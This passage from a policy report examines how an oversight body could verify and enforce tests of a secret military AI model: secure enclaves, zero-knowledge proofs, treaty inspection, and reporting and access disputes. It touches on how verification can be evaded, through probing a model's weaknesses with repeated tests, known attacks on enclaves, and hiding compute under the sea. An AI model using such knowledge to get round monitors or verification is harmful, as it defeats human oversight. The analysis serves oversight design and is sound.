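Releasing only two answers protects the weights, but it does not fully resolve the objection about leaks. An enemy would learn almost nothing useful about a warhead from a green light on the AVNG, but one who learned that this model fails in snow would know where to hide launchers. Repeated tests would reveal more, since 20 yes-or-no answers can distinguish among more than a million possibilities. An inspector who could change the camouflage and rerun the test could gradually map the model's weaknesses. The agreement should therefore limit the number of tests. The office can also classify the answers if the evaluators have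 clearances. Classification can't protect answers given to a foreign inspector, so the office may have to refuse some questions.

An enclave also puts both sides' secrets in one place, and Schnabl and colleagues cite several known attacks on enclaves. They suggest running the same test on chips from different manufacturers, so that each side can choose which signature to trust. They acknowledge that a single compromised chip would then be enough to leak the files.

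### Proof without a trusted chip

A zero-knowledge proof removes the need to trust the chip manufacturer. The office runs the model itself and produces a mathematical proof that the answer came from the committed weights. The body can check this proof without seeing the weights.

*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes how these proofs work. The office's software first rewrites the model's calculations as equations in whole numbers, keeping only the remainder after division by a large prime number, p. Most of the equations are long sums, because the model works mainly by multiplying tables of numbers. A method called sumcheck checks a sum of 2ⁿ terms in n rounds, so about a million terms take 20 rounds. In each round, the body sends a random number and the office replies with a short polynomial, a formula of low degree d. The chance that a false sum passes every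 round is at most nd/p, which is negligible in the many systems where p is about 256 bits long.

Checking a proof takes seconds at most, but producing one is slow. The best-known system needs 803 seconds to prove a single pass through a model with 13 billion parameters. If each trial took one pass, a single GPU would need 67 hours to prove the 299 trials that support a claimed failure rate below 1 per cent, and 93 days for all 10,000 vehicles. The office could divide the work among many machines, and a small image model would need far less time.

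Proving a long written answer takes even longer if every token needs a separate proof. *DiFR* (2025) cites an estimate of 18 days for an answer of 2,000 tokens. That estimate is out of date for newer systems, which prove a whole answer at once. At the fastest claimed speed that Xia and colleagues found, proving the same answer would take under 40 seconds, but the claim comes from a company blog post that has not been peer-reviewed.

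| Method | Model | Reported speed or cost | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave on ordinary processors (Schnabl and colleagues) | 8 billion parameters, compressed | 1.84 tokens a second, against 202 on a GPU without an enclave | Research prototype |
| Enclave on one GPU (Trask and colleagues) | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Less than 5 per cent extra computing, a figure from Nvidia, which makes the chip | Pilot with real secrets |
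| Zero-knowledge proof of one pass (Xia and colleagues) | 13 billion parameters | 803 seconds for an input of 2,048 tokens | Research |
| Zero-knowledge proof of a whole answer (Xia and colleagues) | 270 million parameters | 86 tokens a minute | Research |
| The same, as a company claims (Xia and colleagues) | 31 billion parameters | 53 tokens a second | Not peer-reviewed |

None of these results covers the largest models. The GPU in the 2026 pilot has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a model with a trillion one-byte parameters would need at least 13 of them. Trask and colleagues list enclaves that span many GPUs as future work.

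Zero-knowledge proofs also do less for the oversight body than an enclave does. The office has to see each question to run the model on it, so the body can safely use each question only once. The proof usually covers a version of the model converted to whole numbers, which may behave slightly differently from the one in service. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) proposes a much faster method that opens only part of the calculation for checking, but its proofs include some of the model's weights, so it would be a poor fit for a secret model.

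### What a signed pass leaves open

A signature does not make a test any better, and an enclave could have produced a valid one for the office's misleading figure of 98 per cent accuracy. Sealing the test can also hide its faults, because the office can't see whether the body labelled the footage correctly. After the result, the body could let cleared officers from outside the programme check a random sample of its labels, much as chemical inspectors choose a few buildings.

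Sealed tests work well for repeating a fixed test on each new version of a model, but they are much less useful for finding hidden abilities, because that work involves reading the model's answers, changing the questions and sometimes examining the weights.

The signed result also covers only the file that the office put into the enclave. Schnabl and colleagues propose linking the result to the model in service by giving the fielded computer its own enclave, which would load a model only if its hash matches the tested model's and would sign each answer. An analyst could then reject any flag without a valid signature. This would be practical in a data centre, but harder on a drone with an older chip. It would not stop the analyst from consulting a second model on another computer.

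### Cleared evaluators, foreign inspectors and hidden models

A domestic oversight body whose staff have clearances needs little of this technology. Its engineers can run their tests on the office's secure computers, read the logs and interview the staff. They should still use hashes, which take very little computing time, to confirm which version they tested. An enclave would be worth the trouble if they had to hide their questions from a contractor, or if a developer refused to let anyone see its weights. A zero-knowledge proof would rarely be worth the computing time as long as both agencies are willing to trust the same chip manufacturer.

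A foreign inspector has no clearance and may also distrust the chips, especially if a company in the host country designed them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calls secure outside testing "nearly solved in theory" for basic evaluations, but warns that existing hardware may not be secure enough for use between states. The AVNG had the same equipment problem, but a chip is much harder to take apart and inspect.

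*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes placing the inspector's equipment on the cable that connects a data centre to the outside world, where it hashes and timestamps all the traffic. The host must later show that the work it declared accounts for that traffic. Neither side has to trust the other's processors, but the scheme is not designed to find computers that the host never declared.

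Testing a declared model cannot show that there are no undeclared ones. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight sets of proposals for AI agreements. Six would use satellites to look for hidden computing capacity, five would monitor power consumption, and five would protect whistleblowers. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) considers whether a state could evade such searches by putting its computers under the sea. These methods target the large installations that train the most advanced models, and a satellite could not detect a launcher-spotting model running on a laptop. *How to Catch a GPU* points out that the proposals do not assess whether their methods would still work as the amount of computing that matters shrinks.

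A domestic body has better ways to find a small hidden model than a foreign inspector does. Paying for the model, labeling its footage and connecting it to the drones usually leaves contracts, budget lines and employees who remember the work. If the body has a right to see those records, it can compare them with the office's list of systems and ask about anything missing from the list. A foreign inspector would seldom get such records and would have to rely on intelligence or an insider willing to talk.

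## Reporting findings and answering a refusal

An oversight body without licensing power cannot by itself keep a bad model out of service. If its evaluators find that the hypothetical launcher-spotting model misses 40 per cent of launchers in snow, they have to persuade someone else to act. They can go to the programme office, a minister, the legislature or the public, but someone can block them at each stage.

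### From a private comment to a whistleblower

The evaluators should start with the programme office's own engineers, who may fix the fault before anyone has to defend it. The nuclear safety board got unsuitable pipe fittings removed from a plutonium plant's design without a formal recommendation. Nobody outside the office can block a private comment, but the office can ignore it without consequence. The evaluators should put the comment in writing so that nobody can later claim it was never made.

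An office that receives a formal recommendation has to take a position if the law sets a deadline for the reply and names the official who must sign it. US intelligence agencies have 60 days to reply to GAO's recommendations. If the Pentagon meets its 30-day target for fielding a model, a reply on that schedule could arrive a month after the model is fielded. A board can also lose its ability to make formal recommendations without any refusal, as the nuclear safety board did when vacancies left it without a quorum.

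If the office rejects the recommendation, the body can refer it to the minister. An American body inside the Commerce Department would probably need the Secretary of Commerce to write to the Secretary of Defense, and either Secretary could let the matter drop. A referral has more force if the statute requires the minister to sign the decision, because the minister can't later blame a subordinate for it.

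A classified report to the legislature reaches people who control the office's money. The executive can delay the report by insisting on approving the text, so the statute should let the oversight body send it directly. Committee chairs can also ignore it, and few of their staff will have the clearance or training to understand it. The report will be harder to ignore if it gives the error rate, the limit the office set before the test, and the name of the official who accepted the difference between the two.

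An unclassified summary reaches far more people, but the agency that owns the secrets can usually delay it. Even a legal deadline may not prevent the delay, as a dispute over Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act shows. Section 702 lets US agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a warrant, which also picks up messages from Americans. In March 2026 the secret court that supervises this work signed an opinion that reportedly criticised how agencies searched for Americans' messages. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* records that the Republican chair and Democratic vice chair of the Senate intelligence committee asked the government to finish its declassification review.

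The law gave the government 180 days to declassify the opinion or publish a summary of its legal conclusions. According to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance*, the government had done neither by 27 October, 44 days after the deadline. A better rule would let an AI oversight body publish its own unclassified summary on a set date, leaving out only passages specifically marked as secret.

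Congress can also attach conditions to the budget, for example by withholding part of an office's money until it supplies a report. The President can veto such a condition, and legislators may be unwilling to cut off a system that troops depend on, so small, specific conditions are more credible.

Section 702 is a recent test of a related tactic, the expiry date. Congress let the law lapse on 12 June 2026, but collection continued because a March court order had authorised it for another year. KIOS's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed* (2026) reports that companies still had to hand over messages or risk a fine of $250,000 a day. The lapse therefore put little immediate pressure on the agencies. The argument over renewal also drew in other issues. Democrats had refused to extend the law while they objected to the acting intelligence director, and President Trump later tied its renewal to his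 elections bill, IBTimes UK reported. If an oversight body relies on a budget condition, its request for test data could be traded away in a similar bargain.

Inspectors general, the internal watchdogs of US departments, can question officials and demand records. The law lets the Secretary of Defense stop the Pentagon's inspector general from investigating matters such as sensitive operational plans, though Congress must be told. The President can also remove inspectors general. *Watching the Watchers* (Hendrix, 2025) lists them among the officials the new administration dismissed in its first weeks.

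Staff can make a protected disclosure if their superiors suppress a result. Under a 1998 law, an intelligence employee can report an "urgent concern" to the inspector general, who has 14 days to judge whether it is credible. The head of the agency then has seven days to send it to the congressional intelligence committees. In 2019 the acting intelligence director held back a complaint about Trump's call with Ukraine's president, and the committees learned of it because the inspector general wrote to them. The law excludes differences of opinion about policy, so a programme office might argue that a dispute over an acceptable error rate does not qualify. An engineer who reports that someone falsified or hid the error rate has a much stronger case.

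### The privacy board's record

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board is the main American precedent outside the nuclear field for independent review of classified programmes. It checks whether counterterrorism programmes respect privacy and civil liberties. According to Lawfare, its first members served at the President's pleasure and the White House controlled what they produced. Congress rebuilt it in 2007 with five members, no more than three from one party. It can read classified files and interview officials, but it cannot order an agency to do anything.

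The privacy board's most influential report came out in January 2014, seven months after Edward Snowden revealed that the NSA was collecting records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. The board examined classified evidence and found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the records had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. Three of the five members concluded that the programme lacked a sound legal basis and should end. Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015, though the board can claim only part of the credit. A panel of presidential advisers had also recommended major changes, and an appeals court had ruled against the programme.

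Later in 2014 the board published the first comprehensive review of surveillance under Section 702, which confirmed much of what Snowden had disclosed, according to Reason's *Trump Is Trying To Fire Most of the White House's Civil Liberties* (2025). The board thus influenced policy by testing the agencies' claims against their own files. Evaluators who run a programme office's model on new footage would do similar work.

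In 2024 Just Security's *An Oversight Model for AI in National Security* proposed that Congress either expand the privacy board or create a similar body for AI. This body would oversee all AI in national security systems, from the first decision to deploy it. It would have access to training data, test records and the models themselves, and could recommend that an agency stop using a system. Each agency would name a senior official to notify the body of existing and planned systems. The body would also have to seek declassification of its reports, because a member of the privacy board had criticised the board for failing to do so with a report on XKeyscore, an NSA search tool.

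The article acknowledges the privacy board's limits as a model. At the end of 2023 the board had 25 staff, only one of whom it identified as a technologist, and an annual budget of $12.3 million. Since its creation it had issued eight public reports on counterterrorism programmes and four follow-up assessments. Four of its five members worked part-time, which, according to Just Security, had slowed its work and contributed to turnover. Only one member had ever served a full six-year term. An authority of that size could not test many AI models, so the proposal is right to ask for full-time members and staff who can audit AI systems.

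The proposal does less to protect the members from dismissal. In January 2025 Trump removed the board's three Democrats. One seat was already vacant, so only Beth Williams, a Republican, remained, and the board needs three members for a quorum. According to Hendrix, Williams said the staff would continue existing work but acknowledged that the board could not officially open new projects.

Two of the dismissed members sued. In May, a federal judge ruled that their removal was illegal because it would make the board "beholden to the very authority it is supposed to oversee" (The Record, *Firings of intelligence oversight board members were illegal, judge rules*). The D.C. Circuit (2025) suspended that ruling during the government's appeal, so the members stayed off the board. Their lawyer argued the appeal in November 2026 (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *Privacy Board Dems Say Congress Blocked Firing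 By Trump*). By then, the board had been without a quorum for almost two years.

The remaining board still published a staff report on Section 702 in April 2026, shortly before Congress was due to vote on renewing the law. The report praised the programme's value and warned that FBI agents might now be making too few searches for Americans' messages. Critics quoted in Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026) dismissed it as the work of one member sympathetic to the administration. The board replied that it had followed rules its members adopted in October 2024, when they had a quorum.

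That reply answers the legal objection better than the practical one. The findings may be right, but a report from a board with members of both parties would have been harder to dismiss. Rules that let a depleted board keep working are useful for inspections and routine letters, but for a major finding, the law should require at least two members who were not chosen by the same party.

### Do access laws withhold live operations?

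A legislative committee with a right to see secrets may still be unable to examine an operation under way. Malik, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems*, compared six legislative oversight arrangements to see which could lawfully receive a report on an autonomous cyber weapon within 72 hours of its authorisation. They concluded that only the US congressional intelligence committees might be able to, and only for covert action. In several other countries, the law that gave a committee access to secrets also excluded particular operations.

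The table sets out four of their examples. They discuss Canada in the text but did not score it.

| Country and committee | What the law withholds | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Britain: Intelligence and Security Committee | Operational matters, unless the committee and the Prime Minister agree that the matter is not part of a live operation | The Prime Minister can veto |
| Australia: Joint Committee on Intelligence and Security | Particular operations, whether past, present or proposed | The statute excludes them |
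| Canada: National Security and Intelligence Committee of Parliamentarians | A live operation, if review would harm national security | The minister, who must give reasons; the bar ends with the operation |
| Germany: Parliamentary Oversight Panel | Matters at the core of the government's own responsibility; the army's cyber forces are outside its remit | The government can decline to inform it |

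The finding is broadly right about what these committees can demand, but it understates what they can receive. The comparison omits that, under British law, the committee may also consider a live operation if the Prime Minister asks it to, or if it uses only information that the agencies or a government department volunteer. It could therefore lawfully receive a 72-hour notice but could not insist on one.

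The German example relies on the intelligence panel, but German soldiers generally need the Bundestag's consent before an armed deployment abroad, and the Bundestag's defence committee can investigate the armed forces. The comparison also contrasts a 48-hour notice for sensitive American military operations with quarterly briefings on cyber operations, but it omits section 395 of title 10 of the US Code, which requires written notice to Congress within 48 hours of a sensitive military cyber operation.

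Malik and colleagues checked their scores by running a language model three separate times on the same laws. The runs agreed on 30 of 36 judgements, and all three rated only the United States as clearly able to receive the notice. The researchers acknowledge that this does not replace a second human coder. Runs of the same model could easily share a misreading, and these runs matched the researchers' scores exactly only 53 per cent of the time.

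Expert bodies outside the legislature often see more than legislative committees do. Australia's Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security can examine operations that the parliamentary committee cannot, and Canada's National Security and Intelligence Review Agency has access to nearly everything except cabinet secrets. Governments seem more willing to show live operations to a small, cleared, professional staff than to politicians. This is a reason to have a technical oversight body examine the system itself and report its conclusions to legislators.

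If a laboratory test on old footage shows that a model fails in snow, these exclusions should seldom stop the body from reporting it, because the test is not an operation. Logs from a model in daily use are harder to report on, because they may show where drones flew yesterday.

The Canadian rule is the best starting point for those logs. Under a reform proposed in the comparison, a minister could delay the committee's review of a live operation but would have to give reasons and lift the delay when the operation ended. The committee would receive the notice at once and could question the officials who had reviewed the deployment. The argument is that written assurances are easy to invent, but several officials would struggle to keep a false story consistent under questioning. The paper reports no known direct test of this idea in secret oversight. According to the paper, the duty must also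 begin when someone authorises the deployment. If it began only when the internal review was complete, officials could avoid it by never finishing the review.

### A refused request for logs

Suppose the office has fielded the launcher-spotting model in a snowy region. The oversight body asks for a month of logs showing each image, the model's flag, the analyst's decision and how long the analyst took. The logs are on a new server that the evaluators' accounts cannot access.

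The timetable below covers two bodies, one with a legal right of access and one with only a memorandum. All the dates are illustrative, and those up to day 15 follow the illustrative agreement.

| Working day | Event | With a right of access in law | With only a memorandum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The body requests the logs | The office must preserve and supply them | The office has promised to do so |
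| 5 | The office says its lawyers need more time and gives no date | The delay counts as a refusal, and the deputy secretary must respond | The body can call it a refusal, but the deputy secretary can ignore the letter |
| 15 | The office denies the request because the logs describe live operations | The Secretary must release the logs or sign a refusal with reasons | Nobody has to sign anything |
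| 16 | The body offers to read the logs at the office, with place names hidden and the latest two weeks left out | The Secretary has to explain why this would not be safe enough | The office can accept, decline or say nothing |
| 20 | The Secretary or the office still refuses | The body sends the refusal to the named committees | The body asks its own minister to approach the Secretary |
| 30 | The body has no logs | Committee staff question officials in private, and the body publishes the fact of a refusal | The body amends its report to state that it cannot vouch for the model in service |
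| 60 | The dispute continues | Congress can subpoena the logs or attach a condition to the next budget | The office can give notice to end the memorandum |

Neither body has the logs after 30 working days. Even with a legal right of access, an American agency that answers to the President would have difficulty suing another one, because the Justice Department handles most agencies' court cases and judges are reluctant to decide disputes inside the executive branch. But the body with a legal right can give legislators a refusal signed by the Secretary. A legislator who later investigates a mistaken strike would then know that the body had asked the Secretary for the evidence.

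A body with only a memorandum has less to bargain with. Its reputation may be its best asset if the office has assured Congress or an ally that civilians evaluated the model, because the office would then have a reason to avoid a public statement that the evaluation is incomplete. An office that has never advertised the evaluation has little to lose by refusing.

The office may also have a good reason to refuse, since recent drone routes could help an enemy predict future ones. Hiding place names and withholding the latest two weeks of logs would remove much of that risk while still showing how often analysts approve false alarms. A fixed delay would suit logs better than Canada's rule, because a military campaign can last for years.

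### Signs an outsider can check

People without clearances cannot read the logs, but they can look for signs that oversight is working. Most of these signs can be misleading on their own.

| Sign | What to look for | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Denials reported | The number of refusals and delays, with reasons and how each one ended | A count of zero may mean that the body has stopped asking |
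| Time to reply | The typical and longest waits, and whether replies came before the model entered service | A quick reply may say nothing useful |
| Recommendations closed | How many fixes the evaluators confirmed by retesting | The office may have rejected the advice or replaced the model |
| Seats filled | A quorum, with members from more than one party | A full board may still avoid hard questions |
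| Reports published | Regular reports, including unfavourable ones | The body may publish only what the office approves |
| Technical staff | Enough people to run tests themselves | They may lack access to the systems in use |

The nuclear safety board's count of zero denials in July 2025 did not include the schedules the board had already stopped receiving. A new oversight body should therefore also publish how many requests it made and how many went unanswered.

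Compliance rates should be reported with similar care. The Volokh Conspiracy's *A new report on section 702 of FISA* (2026) highlighted the privacy board's finding that the FBI had complied with its search rules 98.5 per cent of the time. FBI searches for Americans' information had also fallen from about 57,000 in 2023 to 7,400 in 2025. But the secret court opinion reportedly found that agencies had used filters to narrow results to particular Americans without recording this as a search. Homeland Security News Wire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?* points out that unrecorded searches would be missing from both the audits and the annual count.

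The privacy board's report discussed one such FBI filter and said the bureau now records its use as separate searches. Outsiders still can't tell how many earlier searches the figures missed. They should ask what an agency counted before they are reassured by a high percentage.

### The argument over a power to halt deployment

Delay usually favours the office, whichever channel the oversight body uses. Giving the body a narrow power to halt deployment could change that. The power might apply only when the office refused to supply test data or fielded a different version from the one tested. The halt could expire after 14 days, and the Secretary could lift it earlier by sending Congress a signed explanation.

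The British civilian regulator licenses the warhead factory, which suggests that the power to halt a military programme need not paralyse it. A short halt would also give the office a reason to answer requests promptly.

The main argument against giving the oversight body power to halt a project is that staff would stop cooperating. An engineer who tells an evaluator about a failed test now risks an awkward recommendation. If the same remark could halt the project, managers might send a lawyer to every meeting and tell staff to say as little as possible. The body would then lose the informal conversations that help it find faults early.

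The evidence is mixed on whether overseers with the power to stop work lose access. The nuclear safety board lacks that power, yet the Energy Department cut its access in 2026. Britain's regulator has the power and still has access to the warhead factory. Two cases from countries with different laws and politics do not establish that the power is harmless, but they make it hard to argue that giving it up guarantees cooperation.

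American constitutional law is a further problem. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided on 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court held that the President could dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission without cause. The National Law Review's *Supreme Court Slaughters Humprey's Executor* (2026) reports that the majority left open the possibility of protecting members of an agency that "exercises no part of the executive power". The dissent listed the Nuclear Regulatory Commission among the agencies whose members may now be easier to dismiss. According to The National Law Review's *Supreme Court Won't Hear Challenge to NLRB Member Removal*, in October the Court left in place a ruling that members of the National Labor Relations Board also have no protection, because their agency wields "substantial executive power".

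A body that could halt a military deployment would almost certainly exercise executive power. In that case, the President could dismiss its members soon after they blocked the Secretary. A purely advisory body has a better claim to protection, although the privacy board's members could not give orders and have still been out of office since early 2025. Placing the body under Congress, as GAO is, would protect it from dismissal by the President. But the Supreme Court held in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) that an official whom Congress can remove may not exercise executive power, so that body could not order a halt.

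Congress could avoid much of this problem by writing a pause into the statute. The office could not field a covered model until the Secretary had signed a reply to the evaluators' report. The Secretary could sign on the day the report arrived, and the pause would end automatically if the evaluators missed their 30-day deadline. Congress already similarly requires major weapons to undergo operational testing before full production.

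The evaluators would give no orders under this rule, which should strengthen their claim to be advisers, though a court might disagree. Engineers would also have less reason to hide a failed test, because a bad result alone could not block the model. The Secretary could still field it, but would first have to sign a reply to the report on its faults.
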